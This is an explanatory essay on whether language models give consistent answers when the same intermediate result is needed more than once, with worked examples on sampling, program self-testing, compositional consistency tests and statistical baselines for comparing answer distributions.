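# Consistency of Language Model Reasoning Across Repeated Sub-Steps and Intermediate Results

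## How a language model produces and carries intermediate results

A large language model is a program that continues text. When it works through a problem in several steps, it often needs the same intermediate result more than once. For example, a model pricing a renovation may need the floor area for the tiles, the heating and the insurance. When it needs the figure again, it can reuse the one it wrote earlier or recalculate it, and the recalculated figure may differ from the first. In an ordinary program this would suggest a bug, but it is less surprising in a language model, which usually draws its output at random and has no table of named values to look things up in.

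Similar contradictions appear even on simple tasks. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) had models compare points on a line or a plane and reason about family trees. The smaller models were highly inconsistent, and DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, among the strongest models at the time, were not fully consistent either.

### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word, or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token and appends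 it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. The text available to the model at each step, including its own earlier output, is called its context.

There are two basic ways to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that "the" comes up about one time in three. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score $u_i$ by τ before converting the scores to probabilities:

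$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lowering τ raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding as τ approaches zero. Raising τ evens out the probabilities, so at τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy decoding always generates exactly the same string if the context and the model are identical. This makes it seem the obvious choice for arithmetic, though on real hardware, rounding and the grouping of requests can change the output. Jurafsky and Martin add that people seldom use greedy decoding with large models because the text is generic and repetitive.

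Several current models do not let users turn sampling off. The Amazon Web Services model page *Claude Fable 5.1* requires the temperature to be 1.0 or unset, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out. OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings either, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a weaker source that users compiled on OpenAI's developer forum. Anyone who studies repeated sub-steps in these models through their public interfaces is therefore studying sampled output.

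Small amounts of randomness add up over a long text. Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 99% at each of 200 steps. The chance that a run takes the most likely token every time is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Two runs on the same question will therefore usually differ somewhere in their wording, but this matters only if they differ in something important, such as a number.

### Writing the steps down

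A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a parking lot with 3 cars where 2 more arrive. The model writes that there are already 3 cars, that 2 more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5, and then answers "5". Each step becomes part of the context, so the model can use it when writing the next one.

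For a longer problem it helps to have names for the parts. A sub-step is a part of the reasoning that has its own answer, and an intermediate result is that answer when later steps need it. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, take the task of finding z = 2(u + v) with u = 12 and v = 13. The first sub-step adds, giving 25, and the second doubles, giving 50. In their notation the state after step *t* is

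$$X_t = \Lambda(X_{t-1}, \lambda_t)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the sub-task and $\Lambda$ the rule that carries it out. The notation has a strong assumption built in, namely that each state comes from the one before it. That is how the reasoning ought to go. Whether the number a model writes at step two really comes from the number it wrote at step one is an empirical matter, and the transcript alone does not settle it.

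Early chains of thought came from prompting, in which the user showed the model a few worked examples and the model imitated them. Developers now train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a chain may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. The tokens take up room in the context like any other text, but OpenAI shows users only a summary of them. Outsiders therefore cannot check the raw text of these models' chains for contradictions.

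### One product, needed three times

Here is a word problem. A theatre has 17 rows of 24 seats, and every ticket costs 10 dollars. On Friday it sells every seat. On Saturday 58 seats stay empty. On Sunday it sells half the seats. How much money does it take in over the three days?

The number of seats, 17 × 24 = 408, enters three times. Friday brings in 408 × 10 = 4,080 dollars. Saturday brings in (408 − 58) × 10 = 3,500, and Sunday 204 × 10 = 2,040. The total is 9,620 dollars. A person would multiply 17 by 24 once and look back at the result. By the time a model reaches Saturday it has written "17 × 24 = 408" in Friday's line, and it can get the number of seats in three ways:

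- It can copy. It writes "408 − 58 = 350", taking 408 from Friday's line. This is reuse.
- It can work the product out again in text: "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408, and 408 − 58 = 350". This is recomputation.
- It can write "Saturday's audience was 350" and never mention 408. Something inside the network then did the work of the missing step.

These cases differ in where the number came from, and the wording is only a clue to that. When a model writes "17 × 24 =" for the second time, its context already contains "17 × 24 = 408", so it may copy the answer even though the line looks like a recomputation. Equally, when the model writes only "408" in Saturday's line, it may have redone the multiplication internally without using Friday's result.

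The silent route is the hardest to confirm. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* that to answer "What is the runtime of the best movie of 2022?" directly, a model must have either stored or computed its answer to which movie was best. They infer this from the structure of the question, and the inference could be wrong, because a model might have learned to associate the whole phrase with a number of minutes without ever forming the title. This is less likely in the theatre example, since few texts pair 17 rows of 24 seats with 58 empty ones, but the written answer of 350 still doesn't show whether the network computed 408 again or read it from Friday's line.

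Copying a number also requires that it still be in the model's context. Suppose the user reads the answer, "9,620 dollars", and asks what a sold-out Monday would add. If the 408 appeared only in the hidden chain of thought, it may be gone. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 models by default keep their reasoning from all earlier turns of a conversation, while OpenAI's earlier models by default keep only the current turn's reasoning. At Anthropic, when a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to a model that cannot read its reasoning, the system removes that reasoning. If the 408 has been removed, the model has to multiply 17 by 24 again. A user who sees only the two answers cannot tell whether the model was careless or the software had removed its earlier reasoning.

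### Four questions about the second 408

People who call a model inconsistent may mean any of four things. In the case of the number of seats in Saturday's line, they may mean that the number is wrong, that it disagrees with the number in Friday's line, that it doesn't depend on Friday's line (a different number there would not have changed it), or that a fresh run on the same problem would give a different number at this point.

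The four come apart completely. In each row of the table, exactly one of them has the answer yes.

| Friday's line | Saturday's line | What happened | The only "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 408 | The model multiplied again without regard to Friday's slip, and got it right this time. Most fresh runs go wrong here. | Correct |
| 398 | 398 | The model multiplied again and happened to make the same slip. Fresh runs give various numbers. | Agrees with Friday |
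| 398 | 389 | The model copied Friday's number and swapped two digits. Fresh runs seldom do this. | Depends on Friday |
| 408 | 398 | The model multiplied again by a faulty shortcut, which it takes in nearly every run whatever Friday's line contains. | Recurs in a fresh run |

These cases are invented, and some are more likely than others. Mixed cases are probably more common in practice. If Friday's line has 398 and the model copies it, Saturday's number matches Friday's and depends on it, but is wrong. The match is not evidence that 398 is correct, because the model didn't multiply again. Two separate multiplications that both give 408 are better evidence that the product is correct, though how much better depends on whether the model tends to make the same mistake twice.

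The questions also require different tests. A reader can check correctness with a calculator and agreement by reading the transcript. Testing dependence requires changing the number in Friday's line, letting the model continue from there, and seeing whether Saturday's number changes. Testing repeatability requires more runs from the start. An evaluation that collects one transcript per problem can therefore measure correctness and agreement, but it provides almost no evidence about dependence or repeatability.

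Published tests do not always separate these questions. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some studies ask the same question in different words and compare the answers. Others ask the identical question several times, which addresses the fourth question above. The researchers warn that repeated sampling at a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency, since it makes the model produce tokens it would not normally produce. They also note that a model can be internally consistent and factually wrong, as it would be if it gave the theatre 398 seats on both days.

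### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

Self-consistency, the term researchers use most for this, has two established senses. The first is agreement among a model's own statements. Chen and colleagues define it as the requirement that no two statements from the system contradict each other, and Lin and colleagues use it similarly. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a narrower version, the rate at which a model applies a concept the same way when generating an answer and when evaluating one.

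In the second sense, self-consistency is a method for getting better answers. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought for each problem, ignored the reasoning and kept the most common final answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

Self-consistency raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, on a set of grade-school word problems from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. Those scores are now out of date, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the method under the name "Self-Consistency (Majority Voting)".

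The two senses of self-consistency are in tension. A model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly self-consistent in the first sense, but voting would not help it, because 40 identical answers are no more informative than one. Voting helps only when the answers differ and the wrong ones are scattered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that voting can find the right answer even when a model is right only 30% of the time, if the errors are spread over many values. For example, if 30% of the runs give the correct product, 408, and seven wrong products get 10% each, 408 wins. But if 40% of the runs give 398, the vote settles on 398, and adding samples makes that result more likely. The guide's claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples therefore cannot hold for problems where one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

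Even Novikova and colleagues use "self-consistency" in more than one sense. At one point it means that explanations stay stable when the input varies, and at another that a model's reasoning fits its final answer. Below, "majority voting" refers to the voting method, "consistency" means agreement of a specified kind, and "self-consistency" appears only in titles and quotations.

### Three views of what to ask for

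One view is that 17 × 24 has one answer, so a model that gives different answers in Friday's and Saturday's lines has failed at something basic to valid reasoning. Chen and colleagues argue similarly, and one of their tests, compositional consistency, replaces a sub-step in the question with the model's own answer to it and checks whether the final answer changes. A second view is that a model samples its answer to 17 × 24 from a distribution, and consistency is a property of that distribution, so two samples that disagree reveal little about it. Ton and colleagues' definition of consistency for composed tasks fits this view because it requires two routes to give the same distribution of answers rather than the same answer. A third view is that ordinary software, rather than the model, should calculate 408 once, check it, and supply it to every step that needs it.

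These views differ on several matters of fact. Storing 408 outside the model and putting it in the context helps only if later steps use it. Deriving it again is a worthwhile check if the errors in the two derivations are independent, but close to worthless if the model repeats its mistakes. If a result can persist in the network without being written, a transcript is an incomplete record of what the model had to work with. And if removing randomness from inference made repeated sub-steps agree, the first view's requirement would be easy to meet, though Saturday's line would still have a different context from Friday's.

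## The view that a repeated sub-step should always give the same answer

The argument for this view is that inconsistent answers reveal an error. The product 17 × 24 has one correct value, so if a model writes 408 in Friday's line and 398 in Saturday's, at least one line is wrong. A reader can tell this by comparing the two lines, without being able to multiply. Most other ways of catching an error require the right answer or a reliable way of getting it, and for hard problems people may have neither.

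A contradiction also causes a problem that a consistent mistake doesn't. If the model uses 398 seats for Saturday and 408 for the other two days, its total is 9,520 dollars, which is wrong for a theatre of either size. If it uses 398 throughout, its total is 9,370 dollars. That is also wrong, but someone who notices the mistake can correct the whole answer by changing one number.

One objection is that a model following this rule would stick to a wrong first answer. If the model writes 398 in Friday's line and then correctly gets 408 for the same sub-step on Saturday, the second answer is an improvement. Someone who holds the view can accept this, because the view requires consistency only in the finished answer. The model should write that Friday's figure was wrong and redo Friday's line.

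### Checking a program against its own answers

Computer scientists worked out a precise form of this idea for ordinary programs around 1990. Blum and Kannan (1989) introduced program checking in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, and Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990) extended it in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*. As Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, a formal proof that a program is correct is nearly always far more complex than the program itself, and comparing the program's output with that of a second program fails if both programmers made the same mistake. The alternative is to compare the program's answers to related inputs with one another.

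Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof*, define a checker as a procedure that tests a program P on a single input x and may run P on any inputs. It must pass P if P is right everywhere and fail P if P(x) is wrong, in each case with probability at least 2/3. A self-tester covers the whole range of inputs. It must pass a program that is always right and fail one that is wrong on at least a chosen fraction ε of inputs, again with probability at least 2/3. Repeating either procedure and taking the majority verdict brings these probabilities as close to 1 as needed.

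Multiplication by 24 suits this approach because it is linear, which means that for any two inputs

$$f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)$$

Suppose a program returns 398 for 17 × 24, 216 for 9 × 24 and 192 for 8 × 24. Since 9 + 8 = 17, the last two answers should add up to the first, but they add up to 408. At least one of the three answers must be wrong, although the test doesn't show which. The test requires only addition, which is easier than multiplication.

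Linearity tests can't show that a program multiplies by 24, because a program that multiplies everything by 23 also passes them all. Devadas and Rubinfeld therefore add an input whose answer is easy to compute. In binary, multiplying by a power of two only means shifting the digits, so 24 × 32 = 768 is easy to work out. Since 17 + 15 = 32, the program's answers for 17 and 15 must add up to 768. A program that multiplies by 23 gives 391 + 345 = 736 and fails. So even here, checking a program's answers against each other is not enough without one independently known fact.

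### What passing the linearity test guarantees

A program can pass a few random tests by luck, so the useful question is how the failure rate relates to the number of wrong answers. Let *d* be the fraction of inputs on which the program differs from the nearest linear function, and *e* the probability that it fails the test on a random pair x, y. According to Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that

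$$e \ge \tfrac{2}{9}\,d$$

whenever the inputs and outputs belong to finite groups, which are roughly number systems where addition wraps around as it does on a clock. For small *d* there is a better bound, 3*d* − 6*d*². A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs therefore fails at least 2.9% of tests, because each test gives it three chances to go wrong. For strings of bits, Bellare and colleagues proved that *e* is at least *d*.

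In practice, a tester measures the failure rate *e* and wants to know *d*, the fraction of inputs on which the program differs from the nearest linear function. MIT's lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* show that if *e* is below 1/16, then *d* is at most 2*e*. For example, if the test fails 1% of the time, the program differs from some linear function on at most 2% of inputs.

At higher failure rates the guarantee can break down, as the mathematician Don Coppersmith showed with a function that rounds each number on a clock to the nearest multiple of 3, where the clock's number of hours is itself a multiple of 3. The function differs from every linear function on at least two thirds of inputs, yet it fails only 2/9 of the tests. The test misses most of the errors because they cancel. For example, rounding 4 down to 3 and 5 up to 6 leaves their sum, 9, unchanged. The function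 fails the test only when both numbers round down or both round up, and each of those cases has a probability of 1/9.

A program that passes can also correct itself. To find f(17), one picks a random number r and computes

$$f(17 + r) - f(r)$$

With r = 5 this is 528 − 120 = 408. One repeats this with new values of r and keeps the most common result. If the program is right on 7/8 of inputs, each of the two calls is wrong with probability at most 1/8. Each vote is therefore right with probability at least 3/4, and the majority is almost certainly right.

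This resembles majority voting, except that the votes come from different questions. If a program always returns 398 for 17 × 24, repeating the question doesn't help. The self-corrector instead computes 22 × 24 − 5 × 24, or 48 × 24 − 31 × 24, using products that the program may get right.

Testing and correcting a program this way takes a moderate amount of work for a computer. In Warmbrand's version for products of two random whole numbers, the tester runs 1,152 ln(2/β) trials, where β is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict, and fails the program if more than 1 trial in 144 fails. For β = 1%, that is about 6,100 trials. A program that passes is very likely wrong on fewer than 1/16 of inputs. The corrector then splits both factors at random, which turns one product into four, and repeats this 56 times. In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) proposed building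 such checkers and correctors into hardware and software to catch arithmetic errors like the one in Intel's Pentium chip.

### The assumption of a fixed function

All these guarantees assume that the program is a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input, whatever came before. Magniez, in *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error*, states this assumption explicitly and uses the word "program" for the function under test. The assumption matters a great deal in the related theory of interactive proofs. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, contrast an oracle, whose answers are settled in advance, with a prover who can let later answers depend on earlier questions. This seemingly slight distinction apparently makes a huge difference to what a questioner can verify. Programs that adapt in this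 way were enough of a problem that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld wrote a separate paper about them, *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (1989).

A language model can break the assumption in two ways. Its output is usually random, so a failed linearity test may reflect chance variation between draws. It also reads its earlier answers. If someone asks for 9 × 24, 8 × 24 and 17 × 24 in one conversation, the model can add its first two answers to get the third, and so pass the test whether or not it can multiply 17 by 24. A tester can avoid this by asking each question in a new conversation, but that isn't possible in the theatre problem, where Friday's line is already in the context when the model writes Saturday's. The theorems therefore don't cover repeated sub-steps within a single chain of thought, although two different values still can't both be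 right.

### Replacing a sub-step with the model's own answer

Linearity tests need a function with a known algebraic property, and most questions people ask language models have no such property. Chen and colleagues use the structure of the question instead. They require, in general, that a model's greedy answers to prompts with the same meaning also have the same meaning, and they study two ways of rewording a prompt that should not change the answer.

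One is to replace a sub-step with the model's own answer to it. If p′ is a template with a blank and p′[p] is the template with p filled in, compositional consistency requires a correct answer to p and

$$g(p'[p]) \sim g(p'[g(p)])$$

For the expression (2 × 3) + (6/2), Chen and colleagues first prompted the model separately for 2 × 3, 6/2 and the whole expression. If the model answered 6 and 3 for the parts, they built two new prompts, 6 + (6/2) and (2 × 3) + 3. A compositionally consistent model gives the same answer to both new prompts as to the original expression.

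Chen and colleagues ran this on 400 random arithmetic expressions. Each used whole numbers from 1 to 999 and the four basic operations, with brackets nested up to five deep, and each prompt included 3 to 10 worked examples. They used a different procedure for GeoQuery, a collection of 880 questions about US geography paired with formal database queries. The model had to translate a sample of 400 questions into queries, and also phrases from inside them, such as "city with the most population" from "Which state has the city with the most population?". They counted a case as consistent if the translation of the phrase was correct and appeared inside the translation of the whole question, which they regard as a looser condition than the one for arithmetic.

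Chen and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 between August 2022 and June 2023. The two best models, davinci-003 and GPT-4, were compositionally consistent less than 50% of the time on arithmetic and less than 65% of the time on GeoQuery. GPT-4 did significantly better than davinci-003 on arithmetic, and all the models improved on GeoQuery when the prompt contained more examples.

The failures on the two tasks had different causes. In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model got the sub-step right but gave different final answers to the original problem and the version with the sub-step replaced. In about 59% of the GeoQuery inconsistencies, the model translated the phrase correctly on its own but didn't use that translation in the whole question. It might translate "Texas" as `stateid('texas')` alone but as `state(name("texas"))` inside "how many people live in Texas?".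 In the other 41%, it translated the phrase incorrectly.

### Predicting one's own answer

The other rewording is to ask the model what its response to a prompt would be. A model is hypothetically consistent if the response it predicts means the same as the one it gives. Chen and colleagues link this ability to multi-step questions like the one about the best movie's runtime, where a later step depends on the answer to an earlier one.

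One test of whether models can predict their own output used random passages from 400 recent Wikipedia articles and the first turns of 400 everyday dialogues. Several models continued each text, and the model being tested then had to pick out its own next one to six words from five options. The other four were the continuations by three other models and the words from the actual text. The smaller GPT-3 models scored about 20%, the level expected by chance. Davinci-003 scored 26–31% on Wikipedia and 30–37% on the dialogues. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 scored 17.9–27.4% on Wikipedia but reached 59.9% on the dialogues when the options were six words long.

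These results are less directly relevant to repeated sub-steps. A sentence about a quilt has many reasonable continuations, and a model might fail to recognise its own but have no trouble using 408 twice. The questions were also multiple choice, and a model that correctly repeated its words instead of giving the letter would score zero, so Chen and colleagues treat the rates as a lower bound.

### What the low arithmetic scores measured

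The arithmetic result is the stronger evidence for the view, but its scoring mixes consistency with correctness. The table shows how that scoring treats four invented sets of answers to the example.

| Answer to 2 × 3 | Original expression | Replaced version | Do the answers fit together? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 9 | Yes | Consistent |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | No | Inconsistent |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | Yes | Inconsistent |
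| 5 | 9 | 8 | No | Neither |

In the third row, the model gets 2 × 3 wrong but uses its answer faithfully, and its three answers agree with one another, yet it still counts as inconsistent. In the last row, the model answers that 2 × 3 is 5 and that 5 + (6/2) is 8, but that (2 × 3) + (6/2) is 9. These answers contradict one another, but Chen and colleagues don't count this as an inconsistency because the model need not have used its answer to 2 × 3 to work out the whole expression. That may be true of how the model works, but under their own general definition no two statements may contradict each other, so the last row is a failure.

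The third row matters little for the arithmetic results, because cases with a wrong sub-answer made up only about 10% of the inconsistencies. The difficulty of the task probably matters more. The models had to give the value of a nested expression with numbers up to 999 without any chain of thought. Replacing a part also removes an operation, which makes the expression easier, so a model that gets only the easier version right counts as inconsistent even though it has just made a mistake in a harder sum. Suppose a model always gets the sub-step right and gets each version of the whole right 70% of the time, with independent errors and wrong answers that rarely match. Its two answers will match about 49% of the time, so a score just under 50% could come from ordinary inaccuracy. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that consistency rose roughly in step with accuracy, though that relation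 arises partly because the score requires a correct sub-answer.

Division may also have caused some mismatches, since most quotients of random numbers are not whole. If a model answers 14.85 for 713/48 and the scoring accepts this, multiplying that answer by 900 gives 13,365, while multiplying the exact quotient by 900 gives 13,368.75, even though both calculations are sound.

The comparison also lacks a baseline, because Chen and colleagues took one greedy answer per prompt and did not report how often the identical prompt, sent twice, got the same answer. In theory, greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, but temperature 0 did not guarantee this in practice. They also drew the worked examples at random for each prompt, so an original expression and its replaced version may have come with different examples. Either problem could have caused some of the mismatches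 they attribute to the replacement. A cleaner design would keep the examples fixed, send the original twice, and subtract the disagreement between those two runs from the mismatch rate.

The view is still right that contradictions like those in the table's second row prove, without an answer key, that the model made an error. But the experiment cannot show that the models had a problem with consistency beyond their trouble with arithmetic.

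### Later work

The scores come from models that are now several generations old, used in a way that has become less common for calculations. Chen and colleagues limit their claim about composition to cases where the model must answer directly. A reasoning model usually writes "2 × 3 = 6" and then "6 + 3 = 9", and so makes the replacement itself. Lin and colleagues still found some contradictions in the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini.

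Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *DEDUCE*, measured what they call deductive consistency in chains of thought. They took grade-school word problems, had a language model turn each solution into a short Python program, and changed the numbers so that memorised answers would not help. Running the program gave the correct value at every step. They then put the first *k* correct steps into the prompt, let the model under test continue, and recorded how often it had the right value *l* steps later. In the theatre problem, they might supply "17 × 24 = 408" and check whether the model gets 350 for Saturday's audience one step later and 3,500 dollars the step after.

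Deductive consistency fell by 15–30% as the number of steps to derive rose from one to five, even though the models scored close to 100% on the original problems. Pandey and colleagues found that early errors carrying forward could not explain the models' lower accuracy on the altered problems. The measure can only verify values that appear in the reference solution, so it can miss valid solutions that take another route. Pandey and colleagues therefore also report how much of the reference solution the model's own steps cover.

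Despite its name, deductive consistency measures correctness. It compares the model's numbers with a correct proof, not with the model's own earlier numbers, so a model that writes 398 on both Friday and Saturday fails twice, although it has not contradicted itself. Supplying more correct intermediate results hardly affected the models' performance on the word problems, but asking them to derive more results did. If the same holds for a result the model needs twice, the main risk is in recalculating 17 × 24, and a model that has a correct 408 in its context would do better to copy it.

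## The view that consistency is a property of the distribution of answers

On this view, consistency depends on how probable each possible answer is, and a single pair of outputs gives very little evidence of those probabilities. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) object in *Thought Branches* that most research on reasoning models examines one chain of thought per question, although the model defines a distribution over many.

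The same objection applies to many consistency tests, which compare one output from a prompt with one output from a changed version of it. As Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, each output is one random draw, so the two could differ even if the change had no effect. They could also match by chance when the change did have an effect. If a model answers 408 on Friday and 398 on Saturday, at least one answer is wrong, but two runs aren't enough to tell whether the error occurs in half of all runs or one in a thousand.

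### Disagreement between two runs of the same prompt

Suppose that prompt A asks for a number whose correct value is 42. The model answers 42 with probability 0.80, 41 with probability 0.15 and 43 with probability 0.05. The self-agreement rate is the probability that two independent answers to the identical prompt are the same:

$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.80^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.665$$

Two runs of prompt A therefore give different answers 33.5% of the time. If a tester reworded the prompt for the second run and the rewording had no effect on the model, the answers would still differ 33.5% of the time, and the tester might report this as inconsistency under rewording.

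Now suppose that prompt B, a rewording of A, does make a difference. It gives 42, 41 and 43 with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, so its self-agreement rate is 0.485. An answer to A matches an answer to B with probability

$$\sum_i p_i q_i = 0.48 + 0.0525 + 0.0025 = 0.535$$

and the mismatch rate is 46.5%. Most of that is noise. Two runs of A disagree 33.5% of the time and two runs of B 51.5%, which averages 42.5%, so the rewording accounts for only 4 percentage points. The same subtraction works for any two distributions:

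$$\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i q_i^2\Big) - \sum_i p_i q_i = \tfrac12\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

The right-hand side is zero only when the distributions are identical. Here it is ½(0.20² + 0.20² + 0²) = 0.04.

The baseline has to include both prompts. The rewording seems to add 13 points of disagreement if the baseline is A alone, and to remove 5 if it is B alone. In a more extreme case, one prompt gives 408 and 398 equally often and the other always gives 408. Answers to the two prompts then match half the time, as do two answers to the first prompt. A tester who measured only the first prompt's noise would therefore find no effect, whereas the formula above gives 0.25.

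A single mismatch is some evidence that a model's answers are scattered, since a model that nearly always answers 42 would rarely produce one. But it is almost no evidence that prompts A and B lead to different distributions of answers, because the chance of a mismatch is 46.5% if the second prompt is B and 33.5% if it is A again.

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but it can hide or exaggerate differences between distributions. In this example it returns 42 for both prompts, which hides that the model is wrong twice as often on B. If the probability of 42 fell from 51% to 49% and 41 had the remaining probability, the greedy answer would switch from 42 to 41 although the distribution had hardly changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which studies deterministic answers to reworded questions, treats such tests as complementary to repeated sampling but not directly comparable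 with it.

### How many runs a comparison needs

To tell a probability of 0.80 from one of 0.60, a tester needs roughly this many runs of each prompt:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.60 \times 0.40)}{(0.80 - 0.60)^2} \approx 78$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. So about 80 runs per prompt are enough to detect a difference this large, and smaller differences need many more. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that detecting a difference of 0.1 can take about 392 runs on each side. With 50 runs on each side, the smallest difference they could reliably detect was about 0.28 in the worst case.

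A tester with many questions can estimate the average effect of a rewording from four runs per question instead of 80. Two runs of the original and two of the reworded version provide all the pairs in the formula above. The estimate for any one question will be very rough, but the errors tend to cancel over several hundred questions.

Rauba and colleagues propose a test that also works for longer text. They draw *k* outputs from the original prompt and *k* from the changed one, then compare the similarities among the original outputs with the similarities between the two sets. To estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce, they repeat the comparison many times, each time shuffling all 2*k* outputs into two random groups. For numerical answers, similarity can be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The averages then estimate the self-agreement rate of the original prompt and the match rate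 between the prompts. Because their baseline uses only the original prompt, the test would miss the change from an even split between 408 and 398 to 408 every time.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies similar reasoning to whole models. It compares samples from a reference model with samples from a commercial provider to check whether the provider is running the model it advertises. This matters for consistency tests because a change of model between two batches of runs could look like inconsistency.

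### Baselines in published tests

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a measurement of this kind for open-ended questions. The researchers took 30 prompts, wrote four paraphrases of each and collected 20 responses per version from each of 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to an original and its paraphrases. Paraphrasing therefore accounts for about 0.04 of the shortfall from 1, and the other 0.18 is present even when the prompt is unchanged.

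Measuring how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated is sometimes not enough to tell whether a particular edit matters. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9%. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. The model was sensitive to edits in general, and the experiment gave no reason to think that gender mattered more than wording.

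Yang and colleagues also compared the two baselines, using two Llama models that answered questions about what care a patient needed. They tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model, with 10 samples per prompt. The edit had a larger effect than sampling noise in 14 of the 24, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase. As paraphrases went from changing 5% of the tokens to 60%, the share of changed answers to one of the questions rose from 6% to 14%.

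Sending the original expression twice would therefore not be an adequate control for Chen and colleagues' replacement test. The test would also need a harmless edit of about the same size as the replacement, such as writing 3 × 2 for 2 × 3.

Yang and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities instead of counting changed answers, because the probability of "yes" can fall from 0.95 to 0.85 without changing the most likely answer. In their simulations, measures that used the probabilities were much better at detecting effects. But some providers don't reveal the probabilities, and next-token probabilities are of little use for an answer at the end of a long chain. In either case, a tester has to estimate the distribution by sampling.

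### Logical checks on noisy answers

Noise causes more trouble when a check combines several answers. The linearity test combines three. If a program computes the right function but random noise independently spoils each call with probability 5%, all three answers are correct with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%. The program therefore fails about 14% of the checks (a little less if errors sometimes cancel), but the guarantee in the MIT lecture notes requires a failure rate below 1/16. Running each call three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the failure rate to about 2%.

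Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, allowed for noise when checking whether language models' probability estimates for future events were consistent. One of their ten checks is that the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. They argue that an election model shouldn't be rejected for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, so a check should fail only when the discrepancy is too large for noise to explain.

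This requires a null model, which is a description of a forecaster with nothing wrong except noise. Paleka and colleagues imagine one that simulates the world *n* times and reports how often the event happens. If the true probability of event *P* is T(P), the reported value F(P) scatters around it with variance T(P)(1 − T(P))/*n*. They write σ² for 1/*n* and use a normal distribution:

$$F(P) - T(P) \sim N\big(0,\ \sigma^2\, T(P)(1 - T(P))\big)$$

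The noise is independent for every question. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, the forecasts take their place in the score for an event and its negation:

$$v = \frac{|F(P) + F(\neg P) - 1|}{\sqrt{F(P)(1-F(P)) + F(\neg P)(1-F(\neg P)) + 0.001}}$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. For two wordings of the same question, the numerator becomes the difference between the two forecasts.

The check fails if *v* exceeds 2.58σ, a threshold that a forecaster with only this much noise would exceed about 1% of the time. Paleka and colleagues set σ to 0.05, which corresponds to 400 simulations and gives a threshold of 0.129. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.10 away from summing to 1, but they score 0.30 because forecasts near 0 or 1 should scatter less.

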